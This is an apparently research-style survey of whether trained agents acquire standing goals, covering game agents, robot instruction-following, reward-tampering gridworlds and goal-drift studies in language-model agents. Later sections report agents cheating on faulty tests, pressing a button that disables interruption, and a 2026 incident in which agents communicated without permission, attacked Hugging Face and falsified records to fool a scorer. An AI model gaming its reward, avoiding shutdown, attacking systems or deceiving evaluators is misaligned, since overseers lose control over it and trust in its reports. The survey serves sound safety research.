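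In *MineNPC-Task*, Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a Minecraft helper on the language model GPT-4o that must ask one question whenever a required detail is missing. In their example, a player requests a pickaxe and the helper asks, "Which pickaxe, iron or diamond?" It saves the answer as the player's preference, marked as something the player told it rather than something it saw or inferred. When the player wants oak logs, the helper starts with a search radius of 100 and cuts it to 10 after learning that there are oaks within 10 blocks.

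Anyone can look up where these details came from. The designers set the default radius of 100, and the player chose the pickaxe. SIMA 2's weights don't label where its choices come from, so experimenters have to infer the source of a choice from how it changes. Although the Minecraft helper asks questions, it still failed 71 of 216 subtasks in live sessions with eight experienced players.

Several recent tests measure how agents handle instructions that leave out details. *AM-Bench* (2026) distinguishes gaps in the goal, the context and the constraints. The sketched tree leaves the goal ambiguous, and the request for a pickaxe leaves the context ambiguous. A missing constraint might be that the neighbour's trees are off limits.

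Agents that can't ask for clarification do badly when an instruction leaves out something they need to know. In *AmbiBench* (2026), a phone-operating agent called AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Training can help. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and correctly judged whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including those with complete instructions. But the problem is harder when the answer depends on what the agent sees. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that agents answering questions about their surroundings failed to recognise when a question was ambiguous, and that larger models and further training brought only superficial gains.

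These tests generally treat one answer as the intended one, so they measure guessing and asking rather than preference. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) removes details from household tasks to produce requests such as "put a mug somewhere", then checks whether the agent asks for clarification. Experimenters could use the same requests to study preferences by adding that anywhere will do and recording where the mug goes. An agent that repeatedly carried it past several empty tables to the windowsill, even when short of time, would be giving up time to put it there.

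Suppose a robot told to move any can to a bowl nearly always picked the red one. The word "any" would make it unlikely that the robot was guessing what the speaker wanted, so a habit left by training would be a better explanation. Xu, Zhu and colleagues point out in *APT* (2026) that most robot recordings pair many images and actions with a single instruction, so a policy can easily learn to act on visual cues and ignore the instruction. The choice would look more like a preference if the robot reached past a nearer can to get the red one.

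A good guess about what a speaker wants should depend on evidence about the speaker. In *Theory of Mind in Action* (2025), a player in a grid game walks some way and then asks the agent for the blue key. The agent infers from the player's movements which gem they are after, and works out that the route also requires a red key, which the player didn't mention. If changing only the player's path changed which keys the agent fetched, neither a fixed habit nor a preference for certain keys would explain the choice.

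### Standing still when the task is done

Just after an agent finishes a task is a good time to look for a standing goal because, as with an empty goal input, no supplied goal competes with it. But SIMA 2's designers deliberately trained it to stay still after completing a task, by including steps without any action in some of its examples with added reasoning.

The tests also encourage agents to stop once they finish. When on-screen text signals success, many tasks require the text to stay there for several seconds, and some fail the agent if it takes too many actions after finishing. Stopping is useful in practice because an agent that stops has probably recognised that it is done, and the user can then give it another instruction.

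Passing such a test suggests that the agent had no other aim strong enough to move it immediately. The test reveals little about weaker aims, because the training would hide them. It is also short. If the limit were 20 actions, an agent could visit a yellow ball 10 actions away and still pass.

Experimenters could train a second version of SIMA 2 without the examples of standing still, then leave both versions alone for ten minutes after many different tasks. If the second version wandered aimlessly, it probably just hadn't learned to stop. If it kept going to yellow balls, the experimenters could check whether the original version detoured to yellow balls during its tasks, when its training gave it no reason to stand still.

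Stillness is best described as default behaviour. It could count as a standing goal only if the agent failed at tasks for the sake of staying still, for instance by leaving them half finished to stop sooner.

### Tasks that other models set and score

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model sets a task that seems achievable from the current situation. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), which announced the agent, calls this "self-directed play".

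The phrase suggests more independence than the method involves. SIMA 2 receives the tasks as instructions, just as it would from a user. A Gemini model sets these tasks according to a prompt, which in one experiment was to concentrate on skills that help a player advance in the Viking survival game ASKA. Another Gemini model scores the attempts, and the researchers adjusted its prompt until the scores agreed with people's judgements of which attempts were better. The researchers therefore chose the broad aims, and the first model turned them into particular tasks. If all three models count as a single agent, that agent sets its own goals, but as with Agent57, counting them this way doesn't change what any part does.

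With practice, SIMA 2 went from succeeding at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA to scoring above 50 on all of them. Its average score eventually passed that of experienced human players. This comparison probably favours SIMA 2, because it had trained on scores from the model that did the scoring and the people had not.

The same process could give the agent preferences that nobody intended. Suppose the task is to gather berries, and the scoring model tends to give 80 for red berries and 70 for equally suitable blue ones. Training could then teach SIMA 2 to favour red berries, although the instruction didn't specify a colour. The choice of tasks could have a similar effect. One of the fixed tasks was to put out a campfire, and an agent that often practised this but never had to keep a fire burning might start putting fires out unasked. Because all three models are versions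 of Gemini, they may also share misunderstandings that the scores wouldn't reveal.

Checking success in the game's records removes some of this risk. *GTAGym* (2026) builds tasks from the missions in Grand Theft Auto V and uses the game engine's state to decide whether the agent has completed them. A scoring model's biases then can't affect the result, but the missions still determine which goals the agent learns from.

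*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, August 2026) still presented SIMA 2 as DeepMind's general game-playing agent. It also described plans to study agents in EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players share one continuous world, starting with an offline copy of the game. An agent's unrequested choices could matter more in such a world because their effects would last. If an agent gathered extra ore whenever an instruction left room for it, the ore could still be there weeks later, and experimenters could see whether the agent used it for later tasks or just kept collecting more.

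## What agents do when the instruction is missing or goes against habit

An instruction such as "get some wood" leaves only the details to the agent. Researchers have tested, mostly in simulation, what robots do when the instruction is blank, which leaves everything open, and when it conflicts with a habit, which shows whether the instruction or the habit has more influence. The robots were controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents that learn from reward.

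### Robots without instructions

Fang and colleagues took three models trained on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, and deleted the instruction.

| Model | Success with instructions | Success without | Success without, where ten tasks share one scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| pi-0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |
| pi-0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |

Most LIBERO scenes are paired with a single task, so a robot that recognises the scene can often succeed without the instruction. In one group of ten tasks that all share a scene, success without the instruction fell to about 10% or less. A robot that always performed the same task would score 10% on this group, but we can't tell from the average whether any robot did this.

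Lian and colleagues trained a model without any instructions. It succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions throughout.

These robots' default behavior depends on where they are, which makes it a habit tied to a scene. A robot with a standing goal would bring about the same outcome in many scenes, for instance by picking up a bowl wherever it found one. Success rates can't rule out such a goal, because they don't record what a robot did in the runs it failed.

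### New instructions in familiar scenes

In February 2026, Fang and colleagues introduced LIBERO-CF, which gives robots 50 new, feasible tasks in LIBERO's familiar scenes. Some involve objects that had only been part of the background, and others involve objects that were never in the LIBERO demonstrations. On average, pi-0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of runs and the scene's old task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 78.6%.

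Clumsiness explains some of these failures, but it can't be the main explanation. The pi-0.5 model touched the requested object in 30.8% of runs, more than twice as often as it completed the requested task, but it touched the old task's object in 65.6%.

The researchers then removed the old task's object and repeated the new spatial instructions. Average success across the three models rose from 20% to 40%. For pi-0.5 it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so this model could carry out many of the instructions it had failed to follow when the object was present. OpenVLA-OFT improved from 1.1% to only 14.4%. Most of its failures remained without the object, which suggests that it couldn't do the task or made little use of the instruction.

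The habit also appeared on a physical arm. For each scene, the researchers trained pi-0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task and at most one of each alternative. In a scene with three identical cups, most demonstrations used the middle one. When told to take the left cup, the arm touched it in 20% of trials. When told to take the right cup, it touched that one in 30%.

With no demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, the arm failed all ten trials. With one demonstration it succeeded twice, and with two it succeeded eight times, even though it still had 20 demonstrations of the competing task. The samples are small, but a habit that two demonstrations can mostly override is poor evidence of a strong preference.

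### Habits set off by the scene and by the words

Given LIBERO-CF's new instructions, pi-0 completed the old task in 45.0% of runs. With no instruction, it completed only 18.5% of LIBERO's original tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that an unfamiliar instruction can trigger a familiar routine more often than no instruction does.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, separated the two kinds of trigger, the scene and the words of the instruction. Suppose a robot was trained to fetch milk from the left in one scene and ketchup from the right in another. In the first scene, a user now asks for the ketchup, which is in the middle. A robot that follows the scene reaches left, where the milk used to be. A robot that has learned to link the word "ketchup" to a place reaches right. Only a robot that looks for the ketchup reaches for the middle.

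Of six models tested this way, three, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the location they had learned for that scene in training. The other three, pi-0, pi-0.5 and a related model, mostly went to where the requested object had been in training, so the instruction did affect which familiar place they went to.

The pi-0.5 model also seemed to detect where the object was. When the researchers moved an object, the part of the network that processed its name shifted attention to the new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. In this model, words can influence movement either directly or through the image, where the network links the object's name to a part of the picture.

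Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. The arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs with both routes open, in none with the image route blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked. The model had therefore been using the image, but a habit carried by the direct route had often overridden it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, because both routes directed the arm to the same place.

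Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, classified 381 runs of pi-0.5 in which they had changed the instruction or the scene. It performed the original task in 52% of the runs and another task from its training in 15%. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 26.5%, and only 4% ended in aimless movement.

In nine of these runs, the researchers swapped the requested object with another and then moved the other object by 10 cm. The arm tracked the moved object smoothly and picked it up every time, although it was the wrong one. The arm went for whichever object had been put in the usual place, so it had no consistent attachment to any object. An observer might still take the tracking as a sign that the arm wanted the object, because it is more flexible than repeating a fixed movement.

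Tests of this kind are easy to get wrong. LIBERO-PRO, another set of altered LIBERO tasks, came with evaluation code that gave robots the original instruction but scored them on the new one, so a robot could seem to ignore an instruction it had never received. Chen and colleagues corrected this error before running their own tests.

*LA4VLA* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which a robot keeps its instruction but loses its camera image. Opposite instructions produced clearly different movements when the robot had the image, but not when it didn't. This looks more like a failure to connect words with movement than a preference for any outcome, although a missing image is also an unusual input for a model that has always had one.

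A robot that performs the right task may still be using the instruction only to identify the task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, and finds that current models, including those designed to follow instructions better, have trouble with the second kind.

### Strengthening the instruction

Fang and colleagues amplify the instruction's effect on a robot's movements, much as the first SIMA agent does with its scores for possible actions. They compute one movement with the instruction and one without, then multiply the difference by a factor ω.

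Suppose a robot without an instruction would move 10 cm left, towards a bowl. When told to fetch a mug on the right, it still moves 2 cm left, so the instruction has shifted its movement 8 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the value the researchers used for pi-0.5, the shift increases to 12 cm and the robot moves 2 cm right. With ω = 3, it would move 14 cm right, perhaps past the mug. In the experiments, too much amplification made the robots less accurate.

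The best version used a separate model, trained on images alone, to predict the movement that would occur without the instruction. This raised pi-0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often the model completed the old ones out of habit from 60.9% to 36.2%. The gain in success was much smaller than the drop in habitual completions, so weakening the habit did not by itself give the model the skills it lacked.

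The researchers also trained a single model with some of its instructions deleted at random, so that it could produce both movements itself. On the new spatial tasks, success fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and the robot performed the old task in 86.5% of runs, up from 56.9%. Practice with blank instructions had apparently taught it to rely on the scene. Training an agent on blank inputs so that they are familiar to it in a later test could therefore strengthen the habit the test is meant to measure.

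Amplifying the whole instruction also amplifies any habit the words trigger. Zhang and colleagues therefore strengthened the route through the image and removed the direct route's contribution. In one set of tests with moved objects, pi-0.5's success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training.

Other remedies change the training data. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from recordings in which each view is paired with one instruction. If a robot drove straight down a walkway, a vision-language model proposes other instructions the robot could have followed there, such as turning right at an orange table. The model also reduces each instruction to a simple command, such as "turn right", and a second policy generates the matching movement. The new examples are *counterfactual* because they show what the robot could have done but didn't.

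The method aims to make the instruction informative about the action even when the view is known. In the notation used earlier for robot data,

I(action; instruction | view) ≥ H(command | view) − H(command | instruction, view)

If the robot always goes straight when it sees a certain view, the right-hand side is zero. If four commands are equally common there, and each instruction implies exactly one of them, the right-hand side is 2 bits. In that second case, a policy has to use the instruction to predict the action.

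The extra examples doubled a driving robot's success rate in tests with 27 instructions across three environments. Glossop and colleagues also report a 27% improvement for a robot arm that had to pick out objects among distractors.

Chen and colleagues kept the instruction the same and varied the layout, so that each layout required a different movement. A physical arm trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. It succeeded in 35 of 40 when the 400 demonstrations were spread over four layouts and each was paired with a counterpart during training.

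The robots' failures are better explained by the original data, which never required them to combine what they saw with what they were told, than by a lasting preference for certain objects. New layouts alone removed so many of the failures, which would be surprising if such a preference had caused them.

### Adding reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily correct habits learned through imitation. Chen and colleagues took a version of pi-0.5 that had learned from ordinary demonstrations and trained it further with rewards for success. It got better at the tasks it practised, but its success rates with swapped objects or new tasks stayed within 4 percentage points of their earlier levels.

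The reward covered only the original instructions and scenes, where the habit already led to success. This was one fairly short training run, and rewards for a wider range of instructions might have worked better.

### Preferences learned from reward alone

Brown and Young's maze agents had no demonstrations to imitate. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and -0.1 for every other step. Of the 108 agents in the main analysis, 12 trained on one object, and the other 96 went on to a second stage, usually with a different goal object.

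The researchers tested every possible pair from 24 objects, in 100 new mazes per pair, and gave each object a score V, as in chess ratings, so that

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B) / 400))

An object that scores 200 points higher than another should be chosen over it about 76% of the time. Twenty-four scores can therefore replace 276 separate comparisons, but only if the choices are consistent with one another. The scores were 89.7% accurate on pairs held out from the fitting. That figure excludes near-ties and covers nearly 300 agents, including some that trained with a distracting object in the maze.

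Brown and Young use a simple model to explain why preferences from the first stage outlasted the second. In this model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training raises these until the rewarded object is valuable enough, and then stops. Suppose that "enough" is 1 and that the agent learns every feature equally fast:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
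| Red diamonds only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red crosses only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Red is already worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, so the remaining 0.5 of a red cross's value is split between red and cross. Diamonds keep their value because none appear in this stage. If offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would choose the diamond, although its most recent training rewarded only crosses.

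Actual agents learn some features faster than others, and crosses fastest of all. Even so, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses. With learning speeds fitted to the data, the model correctly identified the favoured object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version based only on the last stage of training was correct in 77.3%, while one that included both stages but not their order was correct in 87.1%, almost as many as the full model.

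This is better evidence of preference than anything from the robots. The mazes and the objects' positions kept changing, so a memorised route can't explain the choices, and the agents applied the same ranking to objects they had never seen. But the agents had no goal input, and the tests recorded only which object an agent reached first, not how far it would walk past one object to get to the other. The tests therefore don't show how much reward an agent would give up for the object it preferred.

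The agents of Dorn and colleagues did have a goal input, but it could specify only some of the possible goals. The agents pursued a mixture of goals, which shows that the input didn't fully control them, but not that they had a standing goal. If subtle features of the environment determined which goal the agents pursued, as the researchers suggest, then their aims changed with their surroundings, much as the robots' did. A goal in the mixture could be a standing goal only if the agents still pursued it when both the input and the surroundings changed.

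### A more decisive test

A better experiment would combine the maze agents' training with a full goal input. Researchers could train agents by reinforcement to reach whichever of twelve objects the input specifies, with each object specified equally often. Half the agents would first go through a stage in which they were rewarded only for reaching red crosses, regardless of the input. Training would continue until both groups were equally good at reaching the specified objects.

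In the test, a red cross would stand slightly off the route to the named object, and touching it wouldn't end the episode. With the maze agents' rewards and their discount factor of 0.95, a two-step detour on a five-step trip would reduce the trip's total value of 0.44 by about 0.24, which is more than half. If the agent had practised such trips, training would have removed most accidental habits that led to a detour like this. Shorter detours or longer trips could reveal weaker preferences.

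What the agent does after touching the cross would matter most:

| Explanation | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Failure to read the input | Goes to the cross and stays there, and confuses other pairs of objects about as often |
| Habit tied to a scene | Goes to the cross only in mazes that resemble those of the first stage |
| Standing goal | Touches the cross in many kinds of maze, then goes on to the named object, and skips the cross when the detour is too long |

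LIBERO-CF's published scores show how often a robot completed the old task, but not whether it then turned to the new one.

The experiment would also need the controls described earlier, such as naming the red cross as the goal and replacing the cross with an equally conspicuous object that had never earned reward. Some inputs would have to tell the agents to avoid an object. If an agent reliably avoided other objects on request but touched the cross when told to avoid it, it could hardly be touching the cross as a means to its supplied goal. The last test could give a blank input to agents that had never trained with one.

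## Whether agents come to value success itself or keep goals they were given

Pursuing the goals people supply could give an agent a lasting goal of its own. After thousands of tasks that each end in a score, an agent might come to value scoring well, whatever the task. It might also keep pursuing one supplied goal after someone has replaced that goal with another.

An agent may cheat because it values its score, but cheating can have other causes. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point whenever a camera sees a tidy floor, and it sweeps the dirt under a rug. It may want the point. It may be repeating a movement that earned points in training, without representing points at all. Or it may want a tidy floor and regard the rug as an acceptable way to get one. If the robot learned that the camera was off, it would lose its reason to sweep only if it wanted points. If a dustbin became easier to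 use than the rug, a robot that wanted a tidy floor would probably switch to it, while one acting from habit would keep using the rug.

### Rewards within the agent's reach

The early experiments used very simple worlds. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small grids in which the agent's reward can differ from a hidden measure of what the designers want. In one grid, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step, for up to 100 steps. On the way it must cross a cell that has a 50% chance of holding it there until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables this interruption. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the button adds 6, the average rewards are

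ignore the button: ½ · (50 − 10) + ½ · (−100) = −30

press the button: 50 − 16 = 34

The designers wanted an agent that would leave the button alone, because the interruption stands for people switching a robot off. Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard learning algorithms on a set of such problems. The agents learned to do quite well on the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden measure.

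This shows that training favours whatever earns reward, but not that the agents wanted reward. The agents had practised in the same grids, so habit alone would explain why one pressed the button. Pressing it also helps an agent that only wants to reach the goal.

The simulated world in *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, a base block and an offset block, which the agent can push like any other object. The program positions the offset block relative to where the base block originally stood. Suppose the base block starts at 0. For a reward of 1, the program puts the offset block at 1, and the agent reads a reward of 1. If the agent pushes the base block to −5, it reads 6 instead, and every later reading is also 5 too high. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains that pushing the offset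 block corrupts only the next reading.

An agent that collects apples for reward could therefore earn more by pushing the base block once. But if it learned to do this in training, the pushing might be only a habit. A better test would fix the blocks in place during training and release them afterwards. If the agent understood the blocks and went straight to them, it would be seeking a high reading. Experimenters could also store the goal input in blocks, which would let them run the earlier thought experiment about a switch as a real test.

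### Cheating that spreads between agents

Language-model agents can read, so they can be tested on written rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave such agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. Every agent could therefore follow these instructions by aborting, and one that valued following its instructions for its own sake would have done so.

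When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a later experiment, no agents had an example to copy, but some read a sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the 68 agents who read it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 who didn't read it. The sentence may not account for all of the difference, because only the agents who didn't read it were told they belonged to a team. This is still the study's best evidence that agents wanted to score well, since the sentence told them how to get code accepted but not how to cheat. However, they might also have taken the sentence as a sign that the user cared more about passing the tests than about the rule.

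Examples had a larger effect. When agents could see a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid considers two explanations, that agents take the label as permission and that they learn a method from the example, and both seem to matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

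Copying a cheat that has already failed seems an odd way to seek a high score, which suggests that many agents were just reusing code that worked. But in the audit experiment, honest code was certain to fail the faulty test, so an agent that cared only about acceptance had little to lose by cheating.

The cheating also carried over to a second problem, which came without examples. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no examples on either. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The model's weights never changed, so the increase depended on what was in the conversation. Seeing a cheat temporarily brought out a tendency to cheat without giving the model a lasting new goal.

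The results also varied between models. These experiments mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Training a language model on many tasks is therefore not enough to make it cheat under these conditions.

### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark when about 1,200 of them began communicating without permission. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

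Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by the intended method. They soon worked out answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the scorer also checked how they got those answers, so they spent much of their effort making a false solution look genuine.

This behaviour fits a reward-seeker better than an outcome-seeker or a satisfaction-seeker. A fake solution might raise the score, but it wouldn't bring about the outcome named in the instructions or satisfy them. Some agents may still have been pursuing the assigned task by bad means. METR used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The system classified 97 as interested in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60%. Roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't check these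 classifications in detail.

Some agents explicitly weighed their chances of success. Shortly before submitting its answer, one agent dropped a plan to interfere with the scoring after estimating that the plan might help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining its task. An agent merely repeating a routine would not need to calculate this.

Other behaviour is harder to explain as a wish for a high personal score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. One reasoned that its own prospects were probably "already near zero", so it had little to lose, but others helped without that reason. They may have valued the group's success, or they may have learned a general habit of cooperation in training.

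The agents also tried to falsify records of their actions while describing their plans openly in their reasoning, although a scorer that could read the full record would have seen both the plans and the falsification. METR suggests that reinforcement learning may have taught the agents not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, though they may also have got this idea from the benchmark's published description. If reinforcement learning did teach them this, habit partly shaped even their attempts to deceive the scorer.

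These agents were not a typical sample of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

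The evidence for score-seeking is strong for many of these agents during this evaluation, but they all had the same kind of task and believed they were being scored. To find out whether score-seeking was a standing goal, researchers would have to give the same model unrelated tasks and convince it that nobody would score some of them. They could then see whether it gave up success at tasks it could do honestly in order to score well. They would also need a control to show that the model believed them, since a model that suspected a hidden scorer would still have a reason to look for it.

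### When a temporary goal stays

People sometimes start earning money to pay for something else and end up wanting money for its own sake. When an AI system similarly adopts a means as a lasting end, researchers call it *intrinsification*. Arike, Donoway and colleagues looked for early signs of it in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal in its system prompt, the text that sets out its role. The goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Profitable companies had high emissions, so a model couldn't serve both goals with the same purchase.

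In one test, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal without ever instructing it to change. In another, an agent with the emissions goal was told to pursue profit first, for instance until the fund reached $5 billion, and then to return to cutting emissions. The researchers measured *goal drift*, the agent's departure from its original goal, in two ways:

drift through action = aligned share of investment in a normal run − aligned share in the test

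drift through inaction = misaligned share of the final portfolio in the test − misaligned share in a normal run

If an agent normally put 80% of its available budget into "aligned" companies, meaning those suited to the original goal, but only 60% during the test, its drift through action was 0.2. Negative results counted as 0.

Four models given a simple statement of their goal had drift scores under pressure of between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Emphasising that the assigned goal was the agent's only goal reduced drift substantially. The models may have drifted less from the emissions goal because they already favoured lower emissions, but the messages used in the two versions also differed. Pressure that appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest worked better than blunt demands, which suggests that it worked partly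 through preferences the models already had from training.

Most models drifted more the longer they had temporarily pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs. But in the hardest version, with 64 steps of pursuing profit followed by pressure to continue, it failed to sell many of the high-emission companies, so it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction. Across the models, drift through inaction was generally greater than drift through action.

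Unsold shares are weak evidence that an agent has come to value profit, because it may have overlooked them or been slow to change what it was doing. Arike and colleagues altered the record of the temporary period to separate the possible causes. When they replaced it with one word repeated to the same total length, drift mostly fell, so the length of the conversation wasn't the main cause. When they replaced only the agent's own past replies with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of sentences. An agent that copies meaningless sentences isn't pursuing profit, so this result favours imitation of its own earlier behaviour as the cause, although most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

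The researchers also deleted the conversation, which contained the agent's examples of itself pursuing profit, but left the portfolio and the system prompt in place. Drift then no longer increased with the length of the temporary period. If profit had become an end for the agent, it remained one only while the agent had access to those examples.

Arike and colleagues say they studied only goals given in prompts, not goals acquired in training. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall task. In its example, an agent that checks other agents' work rejects answers that are already good enough. The checker may be putting its own role above the team's task, or it may just be bad at judging answers.

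### Replacing the goal outright

Later models resist pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment experiment with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the models except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, kept almost entirely to their goal through 30 steps of pressure. But several of these models kept pursuing the wrong goal when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. They had picked up that goal from another model's record, so it could hardly have been their own.

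Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited its system prompt to specify lower emissions instead, without announcing the change, and let it continue for 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasoned before answering usually switched.

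Continuing to pursue profit after being told to cut emissions looks more like a standing goal than anything in the earlier study. But the model's own past actions still suggested that profit was the goal, and it may not have noticed that the prompt had changed. Reasoning helped the same model family switch goals, which suggests that the model failed to notice or use the new instruction rather than that it was attached to the old one. Experimenters could announce the change, ask the model to state its new goal, and then see whether it still bought profitable companies. They would also need to run the test starting with emissions and switching to profit, since a model that kept whichever goal came first would have no particular attachment to profit.

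After taking over from an agent that had drifted from its goal, most models recovered much better in a simulated emergency department than when managing a portfolio. In the emergency department, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion.

### How far this applies to agents without language

These language models learned from human writing, including writing about tests, scores and cheating, before anyone trained them to complete tasks. That earlier training also taught them to continue patterns in text. Vaid expected them to respond to a group's approval partly because people do. An XLand agent has no such background and doesn't observe its reward. How often language models cheat or drift is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents trained only by reinforcement learning would.

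Goal drift probably carries over least, because it seems to depend largely on a model imitating its own earlier messages. The XLand agents, whose memory never received the goal, showed no sign of pursuing an old goal after it was replaced. An agent whose memory stored the goal might behave differently, especially if its goal never changed mid-episode during training.

The pressure to exploit a faulty check carries over better, since the gridworld agents learned to earn the wrong reward without any training on text. Training on text also gives a model an idea of being scored, which it can apply to tasks it has never practised. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests language models in the same gridworlds and leaves the objectives and rewards out of the prompt. A model that headed for the cell marked G would have to be relying on what it had learned elsewhere about such games.

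Researchers could measure the contribution of language by training one of two networks on text, then giving both the same reinforcement learning on many supplied goals. Both would learn in a world like REALab with the reward blocks fixed in place. The researchers would then make the blocks movable, show both agents what pushing the blocks does, and see whether either agent leaves its supplied goal to push them.
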